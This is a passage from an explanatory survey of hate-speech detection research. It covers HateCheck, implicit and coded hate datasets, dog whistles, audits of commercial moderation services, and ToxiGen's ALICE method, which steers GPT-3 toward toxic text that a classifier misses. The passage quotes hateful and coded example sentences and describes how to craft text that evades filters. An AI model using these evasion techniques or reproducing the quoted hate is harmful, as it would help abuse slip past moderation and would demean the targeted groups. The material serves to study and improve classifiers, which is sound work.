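### HateCheck's matched sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the *HateCheck* test around such cases. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom said that filters catch people who quote abuse to call it out. The researchers then wrote 3,901 short English sentences, most from templates, for 29 tests, 18 of hateful content and 11 of harmless content. Each harmless sentence closely resembles a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

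Five annotators judged every sentence. The researchers dropped 22 sentences because fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. They also dropped all others built from the same templates, which left 3,728. Agreement among annotators was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect, so few of the errors below can come from disputed labels.

The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, using the identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5. They also tested SiftNinja, a commercial filter from the company Two Hat, and two versions of BERT, one trained on 24,783 tweets and the other on 99,996. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system classified correctly:

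| Test | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, smaller set | BERT, larger set | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive statement negated to express hate | Hateful | 96.4 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| Hateful statement negated | Harmless | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 79.8 |
| Hate condemned by direct reference | Harmless | 18.4 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 79.4 |
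| Slur used hatefully | Hateful | 66.0 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Harmless | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| Hate with swearwords | Hateful | 100.0 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 1.4 |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first two rows both test negation. Perspective flagged 96.4% of the sentences in which negation expresses hate, such as a statement that a group's lives "do not matter". But it also flagged 96.2% of those in which negation makes a hateful statement harmless, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Its high accuracy on the first test therefore doesn't show that it handles negation correctly. SiftNinja has the opposite results because it labeled nearly everything harmless. It caught only 9.0% of all the hateful sentences, so its 96.2% accuracy on harmless negation isn't evidence that it handles negation correctly either.

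Perspective did no better on slurs. It flagged 66.0% of the hateful uses and 71.6% of the reclaimed ones, in which members of a group use the word among themselves without hostility. The reclaimed test has only 81 sentences built on five slurs. Perspective misclassified all 51 sentences that used one of three slurs and did much better on the other two. A filter that flags reclaimed uses blocks speech by the people the slurs target.

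All the systems except SiftNinja did well on both hateful and harmless swearing, which Röttger and colleagues take as evidence that the systems can distinguish between uses of a swearword. But the paper's harmless examples, such as wishing to get out of somewhere, don't mention any group, and the systems may have classified them correctly only for that reason.

HateCheck is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how common they are. Its sentences average fewer than nine words, and nobody knows how often people write similar ones, so Perspective's 3.8% can't be converted into an error rate for a newspaper's comment section. That figure also comes from the identity attack score, and the toxicity score may behave differently. The researchers expected training on more negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) to help, but warned that the extra data could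 introduce new biases.

The problem persisted after 2020. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, and found that they over-flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined language models used as moderators. Some identified reclaimed slurs with reasonable accuracy but still gave the text high scores for hate or harassment. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful.

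*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests four current language-model services on the original 3,728 sentences. Newer models may have been trained on those sentences, which have been public for years, so a good result would be weaker evidence than it was in 2020.

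### Reversing the score of a negated phrase

*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) reports the worst result for negation. The researchers inserted "not" before the most toxic words in comments from Jigsaw's public and private test sets, which gave them 382 and 418 negated sentences. They counted a score below 0.5 as correct. Perspective got about one sentence right in each set, an accuracy of 0.003.

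The date is misleading. Alexiou and Mertoguno accessed the test data in April 2022 and first published the work at a conference in Greece in July 2023, so their queries describe Perspective in about 2022 or early 2023.

The figure of 0.003 also depends on how Alexiou and Mertoguno built the sentences. They chose the words to negate with a profanity filter and with Perspective itself, picking those that contributed most to its score. This selects the sentences in which Perspective relies most on single words. Inserting "not" also doesn't always make a comment harmless. In one comment they describe, they negated two words and left many other highly toxic ones untouched. When a comment is still abusive, a high score is correct, but the study counts it as an error.

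Their own measurements suggest that Perspective had become more sensitive to negation since 2017. The climate sentence now scored 0.952 with "you are an idiot" and 0.80 with "you are not an idiot". Adding "not" lowered the log-odds by 1.60, more than twice the 0.66 reduction in 2017. The negated sentence still scored higher than it had in 2017, because Perspective's score for the insult itself had risen.

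To repair the scores, Alexiou and Mertoguno divide a sentence into segments that a negation affects and segments that it doesn't. Perspective scores each segment separately. If a negated segment has a score s above 0.5, they replace it with 1−s, just as "not" in logic turns true into false. They then average the results, weighting each segment by its number of words:

T = (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + … + nₖtₖ) / N,

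where nᵢ is the number of words in segment i, tᵢ is its score after any reversal, and N is the number of words in the sentence. The threshold of 0.5 is there for phrases like "not changing", which scored 0.034 and would otherwise become highly toxic.

With this repair, accuracy rose to 0.82 on the public set and 0.87 on the private one. A version that estimates the weights by repeatedly querying Perspective reached 0.84 and 0.86. Replacing negated words with their opposites was much less accurate, between 0.37 and 0.42, partly because many insults have no opposite.

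Much of the improvement may come from the averaging. In the climate sentence, the four segments have 7, 2, 9 and 3 words and scored 0.068, 0.034, 0.12 and 0.932, the last being "not an idiot". Weighted by word count, these scores average 0.21 without any reversal, far below the 0.80 that Perspective gave the whole sentence. Reversing the last score lowers the average to 0.09.

Averaging would lower the scores of real insults too. Suppose a harmless "not" splits a 20-word comment into 15 words that score 0.05 and a five-word insult that scores 0.95. The average, weighted by length, is 0.275, and the classifier misses the insult. Averaging would therefore create the same weakness to padding that Gröndahl and colleagues found.

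The accuracy figures don't measure this drawback, because every sentence in the two sets counts as harmless, and a system that labeled everything harmless would have an accuracy of 1.0. The figures also don't cover negation that creates hate, as in HateCheck's "do not matter" sentences. If the negated segment of such a sentence scores below 0.5, the rule doesn't change its score, and the averaging can only dilute the score of the rest of the sentence.

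## Implicit and coded hate written by people

Much hateful writing contains no insult, not even a disguised or negated one. Readers work out the hostile meaning from ordinary words and what they already know.

### How readers infer the insult

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the mild example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners take this to imply that women are less qualified, even though every word is polite and keeping standards up sounds sensible.

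The sentence implies that hiring more women requires lower standards, which makes sense only if too few women meet the present ones. Because readers know that hiring standards are supposed to measure ability, they conclude that women who apply are less able. A firm might employ few women for other reasons, such as biased interviewers or a shortage of applicants, but a familiar stereotype brings the insulting explanation to mind first.

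Replacing "women" with "quickly" removes the insult, even though the sentence's other eight words stay the same. The word "women" is not abusive in itself. A classifier that adds up the weights of words could catch the original sentence only by treating "women" as a sign of abuse, and it would then flag many harmless sentences.

The speaker can also deny the insult by claiming to object to one particular plan that would actually drop a requirement, and sometimes that claim will be true.

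### Kinds of implicit hate

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) divides implicit hate into six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation. The categories can overlap, and together they covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in the study's sample. Euphemism and coded language are ways of wording a message, so they can occur in any category.

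| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Treats a bad trait as typical of a group | A rhetorical question asking Black people in Chicago to stop killing one another |
| Inferiority | Ranks one group below another | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" |
| Irony | Means something other than its literal content | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" |
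| Grievance | Presents the majority as the real victim | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" |
| Incitement | Celebrates a hateful movement or the unity of one's own group | Praise of Hitler with a promise that Germans will rise again |
| Veiled threat | Threatens people's rights or safety without describing violence | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" |
| Euphemism | Uses a mild phrase that most readers can decode | "Help them go home", meaning deport them |
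| Coded language | Has a second meaning that only insiders know | "Cosmopolitan", meaning Jewish |

The euphemism is an invented example, and the others are published. Readers need different kinds of knowledge to understand the examples. Anyone can follow the sentence about the best places to live, but the Disney tweet is baffling until the reader learns that it came from a hate group, whose followers would take it as a complaint that Disney hires only non-white people.

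### Labelling what a post implies

Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 English posts from Reddit, Twitter and online hate communities. Most of the Reddit posts came from three forums for offensive jokes. For each post, three crowd workers judged whether it could offend anyone, whether its writer meant to offend, and whether it targeted a group. If it targeted a group, they named the group and wrote the stereotype in a short plain sentence. This produced about 34,000 pairings of a group with an implied statement.

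The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on these labels. It caught 70.2% of the offensive posts in the test set, and 89.8% of the posts it flagged were offensive. But many of the offensive posts are openly rude, so the model could miss more than 30% of purely implicit abuse.

GPT-2 did worse when it had to explain the offence. In one joke, a teacher calls a Black pupil a disgrace to his race because he throws a paper ball at the bin and misses. The joke relies on the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball. GPT-2's explanation was that Black people "are trash", apparently because the word "trash" appears in the joke. The explanation named the right group and made a hostile claim about them, but it missed the basketball stereotype.

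ElSherief and colleagues point out that 31% of the posts in this collection are questions that set up a mean joke, so a classifier may do well by recognising the format. They built their own collection from 4.7 million tweets, retweets and replies posted by prominent US hate groups between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets on each group's typical topics, then removed those that contained a listed slur or swearword and those that an existing classifier labelled offensive. Crowd workers judged about 19,100 of the remaining tweets and labelled 4,909 implicit hate, 933 explicit hate and the rest not hateful. Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into the six categories.

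Some categories were small, with only 57 threats and 134 ironic tweets. The researchers added tweets that a classifier had flagged as likely examples and posts from two other collections, including Sap's. This brought the total to 6,346 implicit hate texts.

Perspective did badly on this material. For every 100 hateful tweets in the test set, it missed 39 and wrongly flagged 61 harmless ones. That is 100 errors, the same number a program would make by calling every tweet harmless. The test was hard by design. The researchers had removed the words classifiers rely on most, and the harmless tweets came from the same hate groups and covered the same subjects. A BERT model trained on part of the collection made about 62 errors for every 100 hateful tweets, including 27 misses.

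The BERT model missed 36.3% of the incitement, 29.6% of the grievance and 23.3% of the stereotypes, but only 12.3% of the inferiority, 9.3% of the irony and 5.5% of the threats. Irony and veiled threats are probably not as easy to detect as these figures suggest. The researchers enlarged only the three categories with the lowest miss rates, partly with tweets that a similar classifier had already recognised. ElSherief and colleagues warn that such examples may be easier to classify.

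They also read 100 of the model's misses. About a quarter depended on how the writer presented a person or group, 19% on an implied link between two statements, as in "I like him and he's white", and 15% on coded symbols. Detecting others required common sense or an understanding of idiom, irony or metaphor, so no single fix would address every kind of miss.

### Posts that look harmless to Perspective

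Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, selected about 3,000 posts from Sap's collection that most raters had found offensive to some group and that Perspective had scored lowest. Their average score was about 0.17, the same as for random Reddit posts. Perspective gave one of them, a joke that a bench can support a family but an African can't, a score of 0.1.

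A BERT model trained to imitate Perspective caught 97.2% of openly offensive posts and 1.2% of the veiled ones. The second figure is low because the veiled posts chosen for the test had all scored below 0.5 on Perspective, the classifier the model was copying. It therefore doesn't measure how often Perspective catches implicit hate in general.

Han and Tsvetkov's attempt to repair the model is more informative. The model's training data included 8,000 harmless posts and 2,000 veiled abusive posts mislabelled as harmless, as Perspective would have labelled them. The researchers took 100 other veiled posts and calculated which training examples had done most to make the model miss them. Of the 2,000 most influential examples, 961 were mislabelled abuse, compared with about 400 expected by chance.

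They then retrained the model in several ways:

| Training labels | Veiled posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Errors corrected among the 2,000 most influential posts | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| All 2,000 relabelled offensive without checking | 51.1% | 12.4% |
| Every label correct | 76.0% | 5.2% |

Relabelling without checking looks best apart from the ideal case, but when veiled abuse is rare, most of the comments it flags are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 comments were veiled abuse, the unchecked version would, at these rates, catch 51 of them and flag about 1,230 harmless comments. The corrected version would catch 37 or 38 and flag about 240 harmless comments. Even the model with entirely correct labels would miss 24 of the 100 and flag about 515 harmless comments.

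### Dog whistles

Coded language is the hardest to label correctly because raters may not know it. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles from research, news coverage and community wikis in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. Racist, antisemitic and transphobic expressions are the most common, with more than 70 entries each. Each entry gives the expression's hidden meaning, the type of speaker who uses it, whether it is used in formal politics or informal online talk, and at least one real example.

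When a speaker uses "cosmopolitan" as a dog whistle, most listeners take it to mean "worldly", some antisemites take it to mean "Jewish", and the speaker can insist on the first meaning if challenged. Speakers use some dog whistles only to show insiders their allegiance, without conveying anything about the target. Other dog whistles refer to a group through a stereotype, as "inner city" can for Black Americans, or through an arbitrary word, like the substitutes for slurs that white supremacists invented on the forum 4chan.

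Dog whistles also lose their effect over time. A television advertisement supporting George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder. Horton's name worked as a racist appeal until critics exposed it, and after that the politicians who mentioned him in Congress were mostly more liberal. A list of coded terms will therefore include some that people have abandoned and miss some that they have just adopted.

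Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective on 7,665 sentences, made by filling the gap in each of 237 hateful templates from HateCheck with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. The sentences with dog whistles had the lowest average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack.

Some of the low scores are reasonable, because a sentence attacking "cosmopolitans" can be read literally as dislike of well-travelled people. People who use dog whistles to avoid notice also seldom put them in such blunt sentences. More surprisingly, slurs averaged lower toxicity scores than the ordinary names of the same groups, and this was especially true of antisemitic slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as referring to a group, which would mean its scores depended heavily on whether the group's usual name appeared.

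Adding the glossary to a filter would make it flag harmless text, because most of the terms also have innocent uses. Antisemites use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as code, but nearly everyone else uses these terms literally. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) addresses this with a dataset of coded uses, meant to help models separate them from ordinary ones. For example, "soy" can be a food or an insult that casts liberals as weak and effeminate.

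Identifying what coded terms mean is a separate difficulty. Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the hidden meanings of the terms in their glossary. It gave the correct meaning in 56.0% of its answers about formal political terms but only 29.4% of those about online slang.

### How the training data causes both errors

Abuse is rare in a random sample, so researchers often search for it with lists of offensive words, and the posts they find are mostly explicit. ElSherief and colleagues counted swearwords in the hateful posts of several collections. In two collections gathered using offensive terms, 73.9% and 69.8% of the hateful posts contained a swearword. The share was 28.2% in a random sample from the social network Gab and 3.2% in *Latent Hatred*.

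A classifier trained on the first two collections can do well by learning swearwords. Han and Tsvetkov add that untrained raters may overlook veiled abuse and label some of it harmless in the training data.

Classifiers make the opposite error with names of minority groups, treating them as evidence of toxicity even in harmless sentences, as in Jigsaw's film festival example. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high scores to "I am a gay man". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that called "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

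In real data, ordinary words for minority groups can be strongly associated with hate labels, and a model can learn that association. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit of moderation services examined HateXplain, a set of posts labelled by human raters. Of the sentences containing words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "woman", 85% were labelled as hate. For words referring to Muslims, the share was 97%.

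Given only that one of these words is present, the correct estimate of the chance of hate is 0.85, or 1.73 in log-odds. The rest of the sentence has to lower the log-odds by more than 1.73 to bring the score below 0.5. The other four words in "I am a gay man" are common in every kind of text. The sentence about hiring women has no word typical of explicit abuse, except possibly "women", so its score is likely to stay low.

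No threshold fixes both errors, so the model needs evidence other than the presence of particular words.

### Five commercial services in 2024

The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues measured how often Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI flagged harmless texts and how often they missed hateful or toxic ones. The queries ran between March and August 2024 on collections in which half the texts were hateful or toxic. The table covers three collections written by people. Civil Comments contains long news comments with mostly explicit abuse, HateXplain contains short explicit posts, and the last column is Sap's collection. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts flagged, followed by the miss rate.

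| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Sap's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

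Every service missed more in Sap's collection than in either of the others, and Perspective and OpenAI's service missed over half of the offensive posts there. On HateXplain, where people mention minority groups mainly to abuse them, all five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Google's low miss rates don't show that it detects hate well, because it flagged at least half of the harmless texts in every collection.

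Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, published, and 0.739 on Sap's collection. Perspective ranked the posts in Sap's collection less accurately, so a better threshold could have recovered only part of the lost performance.

The errors also varied by group. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-generated statements about minorities, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the statements were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services were more likely to miss hate against people with disabilities, Asian people and Latinos. For Asian people and Latinos, this was particularly true of Microsoft's service.

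The researchers also swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. But "Being Latinx is fun" scored 0.24, lower than the 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Of the effects they single out, the largest was for "gay", which raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with its majority counterpart.

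The researchers connect the low scores for Latinos, which may look like fairer treatment, with the missed hate. If the training data contains little labelled abuse of a group, the group's name adds nothing to the score, and the classifier misses hate that relies on the name. Scoring by identity words therefore produces false positives for some groups and misses for others.

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen to see which kinds of language the services misclassified, using a display of how much each word contributed to the score. Neutral or descriptive sentences that mentioned a group made up 53% of Google's false positives and 22% of Perspective's. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of false positives, depending on the service, and reclaimed language made up to 10%.

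Implicit hate in the researchers' narrow sense made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and hateful claims written as plain description made up another 15% to 22%. In 8% to 15% of misses, the writer used an unfamiliar name for the group, and in 4% to 9% a positive word such as "brave" or "lucky" lowered the score. A service with a low share in one of these categories can still have a high error rate. Perspective had the highest miss rate of the five services on ToxiGen, at 75.4%.

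### Clear errors and contested labels

All these miss rates treat the human label as correct, but people agree less about implicit hate than about the sentences in HateCheck, where agreement reached 0.93. In Sap's collection, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51). Alpha was only 0.17 on whether the writer might belong to the targeted group, which decides whether a slur is reclaimed. In *Latent Hatred*, all three workers agreed on 45.6% of the tweets. Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time when sorting tweets into the six categories, so ElSherief and colleagues hired and trained research assistants, whose Fleiss' kappa was still only 0.55 to 0.61.

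Disagreement among raters does not seem to be random, so their mistakes may not cancel out when more raters are added. In two online studies reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people with varied backgrounds and politics rated posts that were anti-Black, vulgar or written in African American English. More conservative raters, and those who scored highest on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call the anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A majority vote among such raters would produce both errors, however many raters took part.

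The workers who labelled Sap's collection were 82% white and 4% Black. They judged whether a post could offend anyone, a much lower bar than whether it was hate speech.

Two checks give a rough idea of how many hate labels are doubtful. Crowd workers for *Latent Hatred* labeled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, and research assistants then discarded 756 of them (15%) as not hateful. In the 2025 audit, the two researchers disagreed with the hate label or were unsure about the text in roughly 26% of the misses they read. They marked some of these unsure because they couldn't explain the service's decision, so the share of doubtful labels may be lower. They also found labeling mistakes in the other direction, judging 13% of Perspective's sampled false positives to be hateful.

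Missing the bench joke is a clear error, because the joke has no point unless the reader supplies a contemptuous stereotype, and readers need no context to understand it. The same is true of the sentence about the best places to live. Missing most of Han and Tsvetkov's veiled posts is probably a clear error too, since raters disagreed about only 12.6% of the posts that more than one person judged. False positives such as "I am a gay man" are even clearer errors, because nobody seriously disputes that the sentence is harmless.

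Other misses may be labeling errors. Sap and colleagues count their model as wrong for finding no target in a post whose writer is bothered by all-female casts but has "literally never noticed" hundreds of films without women. The raters took the post to imply that women can't act or play leading roles. But the post reads at least as naturally as a joke about people who complain about all-female casts, in which case the model was right.

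The label for some texts also depends on facts outside them, such as who posted them. One tweet that the *Latent Hatred* classifier missed contains the headline "three Muslims convicted". It may be an accurate report of a trial if a newspaper posted it, but it is propaganda if it comes from a group that posts about every crime by a Muslim and none by anyone else.

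## ToxiGen: implicit hate generated by a language model

Posts gathered from the web contain little implicit hate and few harmless sentences about minority groups, and classifiers need examples of both. For *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, about half meant to be hateful and the rest harmless. Researchers now often use this collection, also called ToxiGen, to train and test classifiers. But many of its original labels are wrong, because they record the kind of text the researchers asked for, even when GPT-3 wrote the other kind.

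### Why the researchers generated text

Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, who found that over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in Sap's collection were toxic. A classifier trained on such posts can learn to treat any mention of Jewish people as a sign of abuse. If half the mentions in the training data are harmless, a mention is no evidence either way, and the classifier has to rely on the other words.

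Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen*, an article about the project, warns that writing the missing toxic examples by hand can affect people's mental health. GPT-3 readily produced biased and toxic text, which is usually a fault but was useful here because the researchers could choose the group and the tone and generate as much as they needed.

### From a few examples to 274,186 statements

A language model continues the text it receives, so after five similar sentences in a list, GPT-3 tends to write a sixth of the same kind. The researchers therefore needed good lists. They took harmless sentences from blog posts and news articles, and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave some of these to GPT-3, read its continuations, added the best to the list and repeated the process. This produced 20 to 50 harmless examples for each group, and they expanded the hateful lists in the same way. One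 harmless example is that indigenous people have lived in North America for more than 12,000 years.

To generate each statement, a program picked five sentences at random from one list, put a hyphen before each and a line break after it, and added one more hyphen at the end. GPT-3 then wrote the next item, and the program stopped it at the line break. GPT-3 generated 136,781 statements from hateful examples and 137,405 from harmless ones, with at least 10,000 of each kind for every group.

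The groups are Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. The researchers deliberately left out dominant groups, so ToxiGen can't be used to test how a classifier treats hostility towards groups such as white or straight people. The numbers for each group are approximate, because GPT-3 sometimes wrote about a different group or about none. Crowd workers later read a large sample, and for about 30% of the statements generated by ordinary sampling, none of them saw a reference to the intended group.

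If the hateful lists are about as long as the harmless ones, all 274,186 statements come from between 500 and 1,300 example sentences. ToxiGen is therefore probably less varied than the same number of posts by different people.

Hartvigsen and colleagues report that 98.2% of the statements are implicit, meaning that they contain no word from a list of profanities. That figure includes the harmless half, which was unlikely to contain profanity anyway. Among statements generated from hateful examples, the share is about 97%, averaged over the 13 groups, which is practically the same as in *Latent Hatred*. Some of these statements may still be fairly explicit, because a word list can't detect an open insult in ordinary words, such as a claim that everyone in a group is lazy. ToxiGen's advantages over *Latent Hatred* are its size and its equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements.

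Some of the statements are subtle, though. Existing classifiers gave a neutral rating to one claiming that members of a group "have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". They rated "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as hateful.

### How ALICE uses a classifier against itself

The researchers generated most of the statements with GPT-3 using top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the model's most likely candidates. Top-k sampling does nothing to make the statements hard for a classifier, so they also built ALICE, which uses a classifier during generation to favour tokens that move the classifier's score in a chosen direction. For the classifier, they used HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained to detect abusive language.

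ALICE uses beam search, in which a program develops several versions of a sentence at once. It extends each version with possible next tokens, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats. ALICE keeps ten versions, up to 30 tokens long. The score S for adding a token is

S = 0.5 ln p_LM + 0.5 ln p_CLF,

where p_LM is the probability that the language model gives the token after the text so far. The other probability, p_CLF, comes from the classifier, which reads the text with the new token added and estimates how likely it is to belong to a target class. The researchers choose the target, either "harmless" or "toxic". The two weights of 0.5 give the language model and the classifier equal influence.

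Suppose the sentence so far is "My new neighbours are always" and the candidates are "loud" and "singing". With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| Next word | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of "harmless" | Score if the target is "harmless" | Score if the target is "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loud" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| "singing" | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.86 | −1.96 |

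The language model alone ranks "loud" first. If the target is "harmless", "singing" ranks first, because the classifier's probabilities for the two words differ more than the language model's do. If the target is "toxic", "loud" ranks first by a wide margin. With equal weights, multiplying the two probabilities would give the same ranking. Including the language model's probability keeps the sentence fluent, because a word that makes no sense after "always" has a very low probability.

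The researchers looked for misses by giving GPT-3 hateful examples and setting the target to "harmless". Ideally, the examples would lead GPT-3 to write something hateful, while ALICE steered it toward wording that HateBERT would classify as harmless. They looked for false positives by giving GPT-3 harmless examples and setting the target to "toxic", hoping for a harmless sentence that HateBERT would flag.

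ALICE produced only 14,174 of the statements, about 5% of the collection, perhaps partly because it required so much computation. OpenAI let the researchers see probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, but with ten versions of a sentence, the classifier could still have to score 1,000 candidates for each new token.

### How people rated the statements

Hartvigsen and colleagues set aside 792 statements for testing, none of them too similar to a training statement. Three crowd workers rated how harmful each one was from 1 to 5, first assuming an AI had written it and then assuming a person had. The researchers used the higher of the two ratings, counting anything above 3 as toxic and exactly 3 as ambiguous.

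Annotators found 30.2% of the statements harmful and 4% ambiguous. One harmful statement, that an article about LGBTQ+ issues need not mention trans people, had an average harm rating of 4.0 for a supposed AI author and 4.3 for a supposed human author. A statement that people with mental disabilities should live in their communities and not in institutions averaged 1.0 for both. Overall, whether the supposed author was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the ratings.

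The workers' agreement was 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha. All three gave the same verdict on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. Agreement was higher than in Sap's collection but far lower than on HateCheck's plainly worded sentences.

For 90.5% of the statements, most workers thought a person had written the text. Every statement came from GPT-3, so a worker who always answered "human" would have seemed convinced by all of them. Without human-written statements in the same test, nobody can tell how much of the 90.5% is due to realistic writing.

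The workers also had trouble with coded language, as other human labelers do. They rated a message thanking "MGTOW" as harmless, and the researchers suspect the workers didn't know that MGTOW is a misogynistic group.

### Labels taken from the prompt

In the training data, the researchers labelled a statement toxic if its five example sentences were hateful and harmless if they were not, instead of using ratings like these.

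To see how well this worked, they took 62 hateful prompts and 63 harmless ones and generated two statements from each, one by top-k sampling and one with ALICE. Crowd workers rated all 250:

| | Top-k sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Statements from hateful prompts that people judged toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Statements from harmless prompts that people judged harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Average rating of statements from hateful prompts | 3.75 | 2.97 |
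| All statements that fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% |

ALICE fooled HateBERT more often, with 33 statements against 21, but these numbers are small. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 15.

The larger difference is in the first row. With ALICE, most of the statements from hateful prompts were no longer toxic. This can happen because a sentence can get a better "harmless" score either by expressing its hateful meaning in words that HateBERT doesn't associate with abuse or by losing that meaning, and ALICE's score doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose GPT-3 is halfway through a sentence about a group and could continue with either "dangerous" or "hardworking". HateBERT will probably give "hardworking" a better score, and rightly so, but the resulting statement is no longer an attack, so it no longer tests the classifier.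 Hartvigsen and colleagues present this as a benefit, since the same method could make a language model's output less toxic. It is a problem for a training set, though, because the statement is still labeled "toxic".

A larger check gave a different picture. Crowd workers rated another 8,960 statements, chosen at random from the training data and split about evenly between the two methods. This time, ALICE's labels were the more accurate ones:

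| | Top-k sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Statements from hateful prompts that people judged toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Statements from harmless prompts that people judged harmless | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic statements that fooled HateBERT | 26.9% | 59.0% |
| Harmless statements that fooled HateBERT | 11.4% | 15.5% |

In the small check, both methods started from the same prompts, so it isolates the effect of steering. In the large check, the prompts could differ between the methods, so it can't show that steering makes text more toxic, but it gives a better idea of what the training data contains. It is also much better evidence that ALICE finds toxic statements that a classifier misses. HateBERT missed 59% of the ALICE statements that people had judged toxic, more than twice the share it missed with top-k sampling.

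If the rates in the larger check hold for the whole collection, about a quarter of ToxiGen's original labels differ from human judgement. Most of these errors are statements labelled "toxic" that people would not call toxic. They account for about 42% of the "toxic" labels, or some 57,000.

A classifier trained on these labels learns from many harmless statements about minorities marked as toxic, the error ToxiGen was supposed to correct. Balancing the labels within each group still helps, because the group's name then doesn't predict the label. But the classifier can learn other differences between the two kinds of prompt. The hateful examples came from forums and Reddit and the harmless ones from news articles and blogs, so GPT-3's continuations may differ in tone and subject even when both are harmless. A classifier could get many labels right by recognising how forum users write about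 immigration, for example, and would then flag a harmless remark in the same style.

ToxiGen also lacks a useful feature of HateCheck, many of whose harmless sentences closely resemble hateful ones. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, point out that ToxiGen's harmless statements are neutral or favourable towards a group and don't necessarily contradict a stereotype. A classifier can therefore do well on ToxiGen by detecting whether a sentence is pleasant about the group, but it would then have trouble with a sentence that repeats a stereotype in order to reject it.

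### Classifiers trained on ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT and a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier on ToxiGen, using the prompt labels. They tested both on ToxiGen's own test set and on three collections of text written by people. One of these, DynaHate, consists largely of examples that people wrote to trick a classifier. The table gives each model's AUC before and after training on statements from both generation methods:

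| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap's collection | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
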